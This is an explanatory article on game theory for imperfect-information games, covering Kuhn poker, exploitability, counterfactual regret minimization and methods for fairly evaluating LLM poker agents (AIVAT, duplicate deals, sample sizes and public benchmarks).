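# Strategic reasoning in LLM agents: methods for games with hidden information and opposing players

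## Games with hidden information and what good play means

A large language model (LLM) can play a game through a harness, software that describes the position to the model in text and converts the model's reply into a legal move. An LLM agent is the model together with its prompts, tools and memory. Researchers have built such agents for poker, the negotiation game Diplomacy, hidden-role games such as Werewolf, and long strategy games. In all of these games, the agent faces opponents and cannot see some relevant information, such as their cards or plans.

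Game theorists call games with hidden information imperfect-information games. A chess position contains everything a player needs to pick the best move, but in poker the best move depends on cards the player cannot see. The only evidence about those cards is how the opponent has bet, which depends on how the opponent expects the player to interpret the bets. Game theory resolves this circularity fully for two players with opposed interests, but only partly in other games. An example with three cards shows how.

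### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised around 1950 as a model of poker small enough to solve by hand, is still the standard teaching example. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) builds its tutorial on it. Each of two players puts one chip, the ante, into the pot. The dealer shuffles a Jack, a Queen and a King, deals one card to each player and sets the third aside unseen. The first player either checks (passes the turn) or bets one chip. A player who faces a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may check or bet, and if the second player bets, the first must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

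In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the Queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the bettor has the Jack or the King. These two situations form one information set, which is the set of all situations a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. The player must therefore play the same way in both. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. A player's strategy assigns a move to each of that player's six. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the moves, so a player facing a bet with the Queen sometimes calls and sometimes folds.

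The best action for the player with the Queen depends on a belief, which is a probability distribution over what is hidden. In real poker, the distribution over an opponent's possible hands is called a range. Before any betting, the opponent is equally likely to hold the Jack or the King. If the opponent bets the Jack with probability *j* and the King with probability *k*, the chance that a bet is a bluff with the Jack is *j*/(*j* + *k*). At equilibrium, the opponent bets the Jack one third as often as the King, so this chance is 1/4.

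The pot now holds three chips, two antes and the bet. Calling costs one chip and wins those three if the bettor has the Jack. With *q* for the chance of a bluff, a call is worth this much more than a fold:

$$3q - (1 - q) = 4q - 1$$

This is zero only at *q* = 1/4, where the player with the Queen earns the same by calling as by folding. If the bettor never bluffs, every call loses a chip, so the player with the Queen should always fold, and the bettor never wins an extra chip from that player when holding the King. If the bettor bets the Jack as often as the King, *q* rises to 1/2 and each call gains one chip on average.

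The calling rate matters even though a player holding the Queen is indifferent between calling and folding, because the bettor can respond to it. A player who bluffs with the Jack risks one chip to win the two antes. An opponent holding the King always calls, and one holding the Queen calls with some probability *c*. Bluffing then earns (1 − 3*c*)/2 chips more than giving up, which is zero when *c* is 1/3. If the opponent calls with the Queen less often than this, the bettor gains by bluffing more, and if the opponent calls more often, they lose more chips to bets made with the King.

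Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker has a family of these equilibria. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) indexes them by the first player's bluffing rate with the Jack, which ranges from 0 to 1/3, while the second player has only one equilibrium strategy. All the equilibria give the same result. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) solves the game completely and finds a value of −1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player, who is at a disadvantage because they act first.

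### Best response and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. It provides a way to grade a player without choosing any particular rival for the test: find the opponent that would hurt the player most, and measure the damage. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, write this quantity, the exploitability of player *i*'s strategy σ, as

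$$\text{expl}(\sigma_i) = \max_{\sigma_{-i}} u_{-i}(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) - v^{*}_{-i}$$

Here *u* is the expected payoff, the subscript −*i* marks the opponent, and *v*\* is the opponent's expected payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy scores zero, and every other strategy scores higher.

Kuhn poker is small enough to do the sum by hand. Take a first player who always bets the King, always checks the Queen, and calls with the Queen two times in three. Together with a bluff one time in three with the Jack, that is an equilibrium strategy. Now change only the bluffing rate:

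| First player bluffs with the Jack | Best reply with the Queen | Second player's winnings per hand, best response | Second player's winnings per hand, equilibrium strategy | Exploitability of the first player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 2/18 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| One time in three | Either | 1/18 | 1/18 | 0 |
| Always | Always call | 5/18 | 1/18 | 4/18 |

A player who always bluffs loses four times as much as one who never bluffs, but only against an opponent who notices and adjusts. The second player's equilibrium strategy does not adjust, and it wins the same 1/18 in every row of the table.

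Published exploitability figures follow two conventions that differ by a factor of two. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for games research, defines NashConv as the sum of what both players could gain by deviating, and exploitability as half that sum. Some authors call the whole sum exploitability. For a player who moves at random in Leduc poker, the next game up in size, *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports an exploitability of 2.37 chips, and *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports the equivalent NashConv of 4.74.

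Timbers and colleagues also show why match results alone can mislead. They trained an agent on Leduc with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than that of random play. This means that an opponent who knew the agent's habits could take about 2.4 chips a game from it. The agent lost only about 0.7 chips a game to a near-equilibrium player, which did not try to exploit those habits, so the match result made it look mediocre but respectable.

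The measure can give a strong player and a weak one the same score. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are fully exploitable, although the first is clearly better. The measure is also hard to compute, because an exact best response requires a pass through the entire game, which is infeasible for the forms of poker that people play most. Researchers instead train or search for an opponent that wins as much as possible, which gives a lower bound on the true value. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, where random play has a true NashConv of 8.80 big blinds a game, an older method with hand-written poker rules gave a bound of 5.69, and the trained opponent of Timbers and colleagues gave 8.71.

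### Leduc and Texas hold'em

Leduc poker has six cards, two each of Jack, Queen and King. Both players ante one chip and receive one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up one shared card, and a second round of betting follows. A private card that pairs the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card does. Bets are fixed at two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two raises per round. Unlike in Kuhn poker, a hand can become stronger or weaker partway through, which is what makes real poker hard to read. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 288 information sets in Leduc, while *StratFormer* (2026) counts 936 because it treats the two Jacks as different cards.

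In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages: three (the flop), then one (the turn), then one (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. The best five-card hand out of the seven wins. Two players must post forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, before the deal, and results are usually given in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands (bb/100). A player who folds every hand of the two-player game loses 75 bb/100. Limit hold'em fixes the size of bets, while no-limit hold'em allows any bet up to all of a player's chips, which makes the game much larger. Timbers and colleagues put the two-player ("heads-up") limit game at about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points and the no-limit game at about 10<sup>160</sup>.

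### Regret matching and CFR

Kuhn poker can be solved with some algebra about indifference, but larger games need an algorithm. The standard one is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. A program that computes near-equilibrium play in this way is called a solver, and poker players call its play GTO, for "game theory optimal".

CFR uses a rule called regret matching. After each round, a player works out how much more each move would have earned than the move the player made. This difference is the move's regret, and the player keeps a running total for each move. In the next round, the player picks only among moves with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the totals for three moves are 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If no total is positive, the player picks any move with equal probability.

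In poker a player makes several decisions in a row, with cards hidden at each. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that one can run regret matching separately at every information set, provided that the regrets carry the right weights. If the regret at each set becomes small, so does the regret for the whole game. One iteration runs like this:

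1. At every information set, regret matching turns the running totals into a mixed strategy. In the first iteration all totals are zero, so both players move at random.
2. The program goes through the game and computes what each move would earn on average if everyone otherwise kept to the current strategies. It subtracts what the current mix earns.
3. It multiplies this regret by the probability that the cards and the *opponent's* moves lead to that information set, as if the player had done everything possible to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part. It keeps a player from neglecting a situation just because the current strategy seldom reaches it.
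4. It adds the result to the running totals and adds the current strategy to a separate average, then starts again.

In the first iteration, for example, a player holding the Queen faces a bet from an opponent who moves at random, so half of the bets are bluffs and calling is worth one chip more than folding. The player currently calls half the time, which is worth the average of the two, so the regret is +1/2 for calling and −1/2 for folding. The cards and the bettor's moves lead to this situation one time in six, so the weighted regrets are +1/12 and −1/12. In the next iteration, the player with the Queen therefore calls every time. Bluffing with the Jack then loses money, so its total regret falls and the bettor stops bluffing, after which calling with the Queen starts to lose money too.

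The strategies chase each other in this way, and the last one need not be anywhere near equilibrium. What approaches equilibrium is the average over all iterations; Neller and Lanctot call this the most misunderstood fact about CFR. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that after many rounds each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy of the first player would have earned more than ε above what that player did earn per round. Facing the opponent's whole sequence of strategies is, on average, the same as facing the opponent's average strategy, so no reply to that average strategy beats the first player's actual earnings by more than ε either. The same holds with the roles reversed. Now add the two statements. In a zero-sum game one player's earnings are the other's losses, so the actual earnings cancel, and what remains is

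$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \bar\sigma_2) + \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\bar\sigma_1, \sigma_2') \le 2\varepsilon$$

The left side is the NashConv of the two average strategies. The argument does not cover the strategies from the final round. Under regret matching, the bound on ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

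Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Two players who both use regret matching keep cycling through strategies, yet after 20,000 rounds the average strategy is 33.4, 32.9 and 33.7 per cent, close to the equilibrium of one third each. Against an opponent who never changes, the current strategy works better than the average. If the opponent always plays rock, regret matching settles on paper after one round. The restriction to averages applies to the common algorithms, but not to all algorithms. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) prove that the last strategy of a newer variant converges in every two-player zero-sum game with a single simultaneous move. For games played in sequence, such as poker, they report experiments on Kuhn and Leduc poker but no such proof.

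CFR quickly reaches low exploitability in small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports exploitability of 0.0082 in Kuhn poker and 0.0957 in Leduc after 100 iterations, compared with 0.4583 and 2.3736 for random play.

### More than two players, and games with shared interests

The earnings in that argument cancel only when there are exactly two players and their payoffs sum to zero. In other games, regret matching still drives regret to zero, but the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. No player would gain by switching to one fixed strategy, but the players' moves may be correlated in a way that independent players cannot reproduce. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states that computing a Nash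 equilibrium takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games but is PPAD-hard in all others. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so it doesn't matter if the players choose theirs from different equilibria. Both properties can fail in other games. Neller and Lanctot use the old example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the cinema and the other football. Going to either one together is an equilibrium, but if each plays a part from a different equilibrium, they end up in separate places and both get nothing. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can lose winnings without making a mistake, because in the known equilibria the second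 player can change one probability in its strategy and shift winnings between the other two players without reducing its own or leaving equilibrium.

Negotiation games combine these difficulties. In Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances, and a strategy that is sound with one set of partners can fail with another. Cicero, the best-known Diplomacy program, therefore combined planning with a model of how people talk and play. An equilibrium can still guide play in such games, but *Student of Games* (2021) calls the equilibrium guarantee "less meaningful" there. The paper presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, and considers only two-player zero-sum games.

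### Safe play and exploiting a weak opponent

Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the worst case. In the table above, the equilibrium strategy won 1/18 of a chip from the player who never bluffs and the same from the player who always does. A best response won twice as much from the first and five times as much from the second. Equilibrium play is defensive: it wins something when opponents make plainly bad moves, such as folding a King, but it often fails to exploit most of their errors.

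The best response is also risky, because the more a strategy relies on beliefs about the opponent, the more it loses when those beliefs are wrong or out of date. Suppose the second player decides that the opponent bluffs constantly, and so calls with the Queen every time. This wins 5/18 of a chip per hand while the opponent really does bluff every time. If the opponent then stops bluffing altogether, it loses 1/18 per hand, whereas the equilibrium strategy would still have won 1/18. An opponent may also create a false belief on purpose.

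The restricted Nash response is one of several compromises between equilibrium play and a best response. It computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent follows the suspected pattern with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play anything. Setting *p* to zero gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to one gives a full best response. Intermediate values can offer a very favourable trade-off. Against one Leduc opponent with many small flaws, Li and Huang found that *p* = 0.5 secured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability. A player that switched at random between the equilibrium strategy and the best response was far more exploitable, at 2.04 chips a hand, against 0.15 for Li and Huang's own method. Their method computes the exploitability of each new strategy before playing it and discards any that exceeds a set budget.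 This check needs an exact best response, so it works in Leduc but not in full hold'em.

Winning by a large margin against weak opponents and losing by only a small margin to a solver are evidence of different skills, and an agent may have either one without the other.

### From Libratus to LLM agents

The first programs to beat people at poker were specialized systems built around CFR and a great deal of computing. Zinkevich and colleagues could not run CFR on all of limit hold'em, so they grouped similar hands and solved the resulting smaller game, which had about 1.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> states instead of 9 × 10<sup>17</sup>. After two billion iterations, the strategy was exploitable by 0.22 bb/100 in the simplified game, but this did not limit how much an opponent could win in the real one. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta solved heads-up limit hold'em for practical purposes,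 without the simplification. Their program, Cepheus, ran a faster variant called CFR+ on 4,800 processors for 68 days and came within 0.1 bb/100 of perfect play.

No-limit hold'em was too large for that approach. In 2017, Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, and DeepStack, an independently developed program, both beat professionals at the heads-up game. *Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Nebel and Mattmüller, describes how a program of this kind works. CFR computes a coarse strategy for the whole game in advance. During play, a second solver works out the later betting rounds in finer detail. Overnight, the program fills in parts of the game that the coarse strategy covered in too little detail. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus used over 15 million core-hours.

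Pluribus followed in 2019 and reached expert level in six-player no-limit hold'em, again with a form of CFR. The method had no theoretical guarantee of working with six players, so this result shows that it can work without one, at least in poker, where players have little room to form alliances. DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, plays Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces, and reached the level of expert human players. Instead of tracking regrets, it trained a neural network by self-play (games against copies of itself). Its learning rule, regularised Nash dynamics, adds a term that rewards randomness, which damps the cycling between strategies seen in rock-paper-scissors.

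An LLM agent has no table of regrets and, unless someone has trained it on the game, no experience of play. It has learned about poker from text, and Li and colleagues note that the leading models can explain pot odds and ranges fluently but still apply the wrong idea to a particular hand. The same model can play Kuhn poker, Werewolf and Diplomacy without retraining, and it can read and write messages, which Libratus could not do, but nothing in its design pushes its moves towards an equilibrium.

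An LLM agent may fall short on each of the concepts from Kuhn poker. Mixed strategies require randomness, but a model at temperature 0 always selects the most likely next word, so it will generally make the same move whenever it gets the same text. It cannot bluff one time in three unless the harness or a higher temperature adds randomness. Information sets also depend on the harness. Garrido-Merchán points out that a model whose context window has dropped the early moves has lost perfect recall, the knowledge of its own past that the theory above assumes. An LLM's moves can also contradict its stated beliefs, since it may give a sensible estimate of the opponent's cards and then act as if it had given a different one.

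In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small open models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, play Kuhn poker, Leduc and three other games. At every decision, they separately asked the model for its beliefs about what was hidden. Compared with the correct beliefs against an equilibrium opponent, the models misplaced 25 to 29 per cent of the probability. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where equilibrium play varied with the situation, the model's move never changed. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the results are only weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, but the method can be used with any model in a game small enough to solve.

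## Setting up a fair test of play

Kingston and colleagues used games small enough to solve, so they could check a model's beliefs against the right answer. In full hold'em, an evaluator mostly has to judge an agent by its results. Those results depend on the game, the harness, the opponents, the number of hands and the scoring method, and changing any of these can change which agent ranks first.

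### The game

Softmax, which hosts contests between AI agents, runs a poker environment that covers Kuhn, Leduc, and two-player and six-player hold'em. It computes each agent's exploitability exactly in Kuhn and Leduc, which are small enough to allow this. However, researchers have published solutions to both games many times, so a model may play them well from memory.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by generating new games. Its program creates a two-player zero-sum card game from a random seed. It sets the deck, the private cards, the rounds of betting, bidding or simultaneous moves, and the conditions that trigger each round, then writes the rulebook. In one of the games, each player has ten chips and three cards from an eight-card deck. Between betting rounds, a player may peek at an opponent's card, with a 50 per cent chance of having to pay a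 chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of Jacks and minus 3 for each King. The program kept 2,000 of 12,351 generated games after discarding those that were lopsided or trivial, such as games in which one seat won more than 65 per cent of decided deals under random play.

Twelve models played 50 of these games in April, May and September 2026, in 40,412 matches of one deal each. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above the average model (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.94), but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all within 0.1 of it. Llama 3.3 70B came last at −2.56. The models' estimated strengths on the 50 games predicted their order on ten new ones with a rank correlation of 0.96, which would be surprising if they were relying on remembered solutions. Models can still use general card sense under new rules, which is what Shadarevian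 and colleagues want to measure.

The models differed more in performance on the more complex games. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips a game over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight most complex, or 1.7 times as large. Higher stakes explain part of this increase, since the ratio falls to 1.35 when each game is scaled by how much its payoffs vary under random play.

### The harness and the prompt

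A test harness needs a rule for handling illegal or missing moves. In GENSTRAT, it repairs small formatting faults and otherwise plays a random legal move, which affected at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves. At 5 per cent, the score would partly measure formatting. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) therefore records invalid moves and timeouts separately from the poker score. The accuracy of the rules text matters too. After their tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues found that 12 rulebooks misstated when a player pays a hidden cost. They replayed games with corrected text and code, and no model's ranking changed by more than one place.

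The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 with a plain prompt lost 17.0 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) to a near-equilibrium program, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4. With PokerSkill, Li and colleagues' system for putting expert poker rules into the prompt, they lost 8.7 and 8.0. The two models changed order, although neither difference between them is larger than the error margins. Li and colleagues also ran their rules without a language model, always taking the first move the rules allowed. This lost 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. Without that baseline, a reader could not tell how much of an agent's strength came from the model.

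Settings outside the prompt also need to be equal, or at least reported. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high thinking budgets in four model families on identical deals. All four earned more with the higher budget, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips a game, though only the largest gain was statistically significant.

### Four kinds of opponent

| Opponent | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
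|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as always calling | The agent can profit from a plain weakness | Whether it can defend against an opponent who adapts |
| Other LLM agents | The agent does well in this field of players | How it would do in another field, or against sound play |
| A near-equilibrium program | The agent makes few moves that lose value against sound play | Whether it mixes its moves correctly or can exploit weak players |
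| A trained exploiter | This exploiter found no large weakness | Whether a better exploiter would |

Fixed-rule opponents take little compute to run, and they also test how an agent uses information about its opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues had three LLMs write complete strategy programs for 20 of the generated games. In five games that the researchers could solve, they scored each model's play against a program from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. When the program was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Both scored about 1 when the prompt described the program. These were single deals, so the models had almost no chance to learn the hidden program's patterns from play. Testing that skill requires many deals against the same opponent and an agent that remembers them.

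Matches between LLMs measure only their relative strength. Adding one very weak model can change the ranking, because the winner may be the model that won the most from it. Equilibrium opponents give a fixed reference point. Over 27 generated games with exact solutions, the five frontier models tested broke even against equilibrium play (−0.004 chips a deal), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal.

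Training an opponent to exploit the agent comes closest to measuring exploitability, as Timbers and colleagues showed, but the opponent needs a great deal of practice against the agent. Li and colleagues paid $0.07 to $0.30 a hand for model calls, so a million practice hands would cost $70,000 to $300,000. Shadarevian and colleagues used a cheaper method in their solved games. They computed a best response to the models' recorded moves, assuming that the models would otherwise play equilibrium moves. This best response gained about 0.06 chips a deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. The models' true exploitability may be higher, since their unrecorded moves may not be equilibrium moves.

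### How many hands a result needs

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which a program played a million hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against itself, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation of a single hand's result was 13 big blinds. A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand, so the standard deviation is about 260 times the professional's edge.

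Luck averages out slowly. After *n* hands, the standard deviation of the average result is 13/√*n*, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side. For the interval to be as narrow as the edge itself,

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 13}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 260{,}000$$

With this many hands, an agent whose true edge is 5 bb/100 still has only an even chance of a statistically significant win. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes about 530,000 hands. For a match of 80,000 hands, the formula gives an interval of ±9 bb/100, which fits the result of a real match of that length. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to four professionals by just over 9 bb/100, and *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) places that loss on the edge of statistical significance.

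Duplicate deals remove some of the luck. The agents play each shuffled deck twice and swap seats in between, so each gets the other's cards once. If *r* is the correlation between an agent's results in the two hands, the number of hands needed is multiplied by 1 + *r*. Good cards for one agent become good cards for the other, so *r* should be negative, and at −0.5 the test needs half as many hands. An evaluator can estimate *r* from the first few hundred pairs. The luck doesn't cancel completely because the agents play differently. For example, one may fold a hand before the flop that the other bets to the river. The agents must not remember the first hand when they play the second, or they will know the cards.

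### AIVAT

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, goes further and subtracts an estimate of the luck in each hand. In the notation of Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, slightly simplified, the adjusted result is

$$Y = X + \sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{a} p_h(a)\,v(ha) - v(hA_h)\Big)$$

Here *X* is the number of chips the agent won. The outer sum runs over the points *h* in the hand where something random happened and the evaluator knows the probabilities *p*. These points include every deal of a card and every move by a player whose strategy is known. *A* is what actually happened at that point, and *v* is an estimate of how many chips the agent can expect to win from there. Each term is the expected value just before the random event minus the value just after it, so a lucky card lowers the adjusted result and an unlucky one raises it.

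A hand of Kuhn poker illustrates the sum. Suppose the first player gets the King, the second gets the Jack, and the first bets and wins one chip when the second folds. At equilibrium, the first player expects −1/18 of a chip before the deal, 7/6 after getting the King, and 1 once the other card is the Jack. The corrections are −1/18 − 7/6 for the King and 7/6 − 1 for the Jack, which add up to −19/18. The adjusted result is 1 − 19/18 = −1/18. This equals the value of the game after a single hand because the player did no better or worse than equilibrium play. If the player had instead checked and then folded the King to a bluff, the same corrections would have changed a loss of 1 chip to a loss of 2.06.

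The method is unbiased whatever values *v* takes. Each correction subtracts *v*(*hA*) from a sum equal to its expected value, so the corrections average to zero. A poor estimate removes less luck but does not favour any player. This holds only if the evaluator fixes *v* before seeing the hand. Tuning it afterwards can produce a statistically significant result where no real difference exists.

The full method also replaces *X* with an average of the result over all the hands a player might have held, weighted by how likely each hand was to produce the observed moves. The evaluator can compute this average if that player's strategy is known. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains that this works because the other players would have acted identically whatever hidden cards that player held.

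LLM agents' move probabilities are not usually available, so the opponent must be the player whose strategy is known. In a match between two LLMs, only the cards have known probabilities, and AIVAT reduces to MIVAT, an older method that corrects only for the cards. The table applies the calculation above to each method.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands for an interval of ±5 bb/100 | Hands for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 bb/100 edge |
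|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 260,000 | 530,000 |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 10.6 | 174,000 | 356,000 |
| Duplicate deals, if *r* = −0.5 | 9.2 (effective) | 130,000 | 265,000 |
| AIVAT, values from a small simplified game | 4.0 | 25,000 | 51,000 |
| AIVAT, values from a strong modern program | 2.1 | 7,100 | 14,500 |

The last row comes from the GTO Wizard Benchmark, a public test in which agents play against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of 3.04 bb/100 for GPT-5.3 after 5,000 hands, which implies a standard deviation of 2.1 big blinds per hand. Agents that play larger pots have larger standard errors.

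Published estimates of how much AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed disagree. Provost and colleagues give a tenfold saving, and Li and colleagues, in the PokerSkill paper, give about thirtyfold. The tenfold figure comes from the 2016 experiment, where the standard deviation fell from 26.0 to 8.1 chips. That is a ratio of 3.2, and the saving in hands is its square, 10.3. The experiment took its value estimates from a simplified game that could not tell most card situations apart. With DeepStack's better values, Burch and colleagues report an 85 per cent cut in standard deviation in its match against professionals, or 44 times fewer hands, though the overall intervals in their results, ±22.0 and ±4.0 bb/100, imply about 30 times fewer. Li and colleagues made the most direct check in *AV-AIVAT*, comparing raw and adjusted results for 71,439 hands by 15 LLM agent configurations, and found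 a median saving of 54-fold. Tenfold is therefore too low for tests against GTO Wizard AI, and thirtyfold is somewhat cautious.

Adjusting for luck can reverse a result. After about 3,000 hands, DeepStack was 8.7 bb/100 behind one professional, with an interval of ±75. After adjustment, it was 41 bb/100 ahead, ±14. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, GPT-5.4 won 29.1 bb/100 in chips. Averaging over the hands its opponent might have held reduces this to 5.5. Subtracting an estimated 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for favorable random moves by its opponent leaves a loss of 17.8.

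The simplest plan is to fix the number of hands in advance. Evaluators who instead keep checking the interval and stop at the first significant result will often be misled. In a simulated leaderboard of equally strong agents, Li and colleagues found that this habit produced a false winner 61 per cent of the time. They propose a confidence sequence, an interval wide enough to stay valid throughout the test, so the evaluator may stop at any time. The practical version is only approximately valid, and only for large samples. With it, AIVAT reached a precision of ±1 big blind per hand 74 times sooner than raw results did, but that is ±100 bb/100, far too coarse for most comparisons between agents. The width of the exact version depends on the largest possible result of a hand, which is very large in no-limit poker, and AIVAT's speedup there was only a factor of 1.37.

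### Four public contests and their scores

PokerBattle.ai, a 2025 tournament built by the developer Max Pavlov, drew wide press coverage. Nine models got the same prompt and $100,000 each, and played no-limit hold'em with blinds of $10 and $20. They played 3,799 hands over five days, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796.

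If o3 played every hand, its profit of 1,835 big blinds comes to 48 bb/100. Assuming a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the 95 per cent interval is ±41 bb/100, so the result would be just significant for a model picked in advance. But o3 was the best of nine, and among nine equally good players, at least one would do this well by luck in about one tournament in ten. The order at the top is even less certain, because o3 finished 4 bb/100 ahead of Claude and it would take about 800,000 hands to establish a gap of that size. These estimates depend on the standard deviation, which is a guess for a nine-player table, where players fold more hands but several can contest the same pot. An analyst quoted in Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* also called the sample too small. Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, almost the same amount as the top three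 won between them ($99,128), so the ranking may largely reflect which models were best at beating Llama.

Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind launched with Kaggle, used the two-player game. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a leaderboard whose top eight models then met in a knockout from 2 to 4 February 2026. The title of an interview by the poker player Liv Boeree, quoted in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026), gives the number of hands as 900,000. If eight models had shared these two-player hands equally, each would have played 225,000, enough to estimate its average result to within about 5 bb/100. The leaderboard is better evidence than the knockout, which loses much of that precision because one unlucky match removes a model.

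Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) seats ten models at a table for games of 100 hands, with chips carried over between hands and no second buy-in. Seventeen models played a total of 20,000 hands. To control for luck, Vals AI began with ten fixed sets of shuffles and played each with ten random seatings. It ranks models with TrueSkill, a system that turns finishing orders into ratings. GPT-5.2 came first with 1,132, where 1,000 is the baseline, but Vals AI concludes that no model dominated. When scores depend on finishing order, a model can place well without winning many chips, by avoiding large losses while others go broke. The scoring method can noticeably change a ranking. When Shadarevian and colleagues rescored their tournament by wins instead of chips, the rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.77.

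*Poker Arena*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. It scores them on chips won and on nine skills, such as choosing bet sizes and using position. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, $15,730, and finished first in 14 sessions, where seven equal players would average about seven each. However, it ranked only fifth on the average of the nine skills. Either the skills leave out much of what wins chips, or the chip result still contains a lot of luck, which 50,000 hands are too few to rule out. Memory carried over between sessions helped some models and hurt others, so turning it on can also change the rankings.

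### The GTO Wizard Benchmark and what its score leaves out

The GTO Wizard Benchmark avoids most of these problems. Every agent faces the same opponent. In 2022, that opponent beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. The game is two-player no-limit hold'em, and both players start every hand with 200 big blinds, so hands are independent. The server deals the cards, keeps track of the position and applies AIVAT. Anyone can connect an agent and appear on the public leaderboard.

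In their own tests, from March 2026, Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands without tools. The prompt contained the rules, the model's cards, the betting history, the legal moves and a statement that the opponent approximates a Nash equilibrium. The model returned a move and a reason of one or two sentences. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16.0 big blinds per 100 hands. Testing 14 models cost about $5,200. GPT-5.4 alone cost $1,915 and ran for 636 hours.

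The error margins in the main results are not directly comparable across models. The figure after ± is one standard error for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 but a 95 per cent interval, about twice as wide, for the Claude and Gemini models. The margins of ±8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±3 for GPT-5.3 therefore exaggerate the difference in precision, since the standard errors are 4.4 and 3.0. The gap between the two models is 4.3 bb/100, which is smaller than the standard error of that difference.

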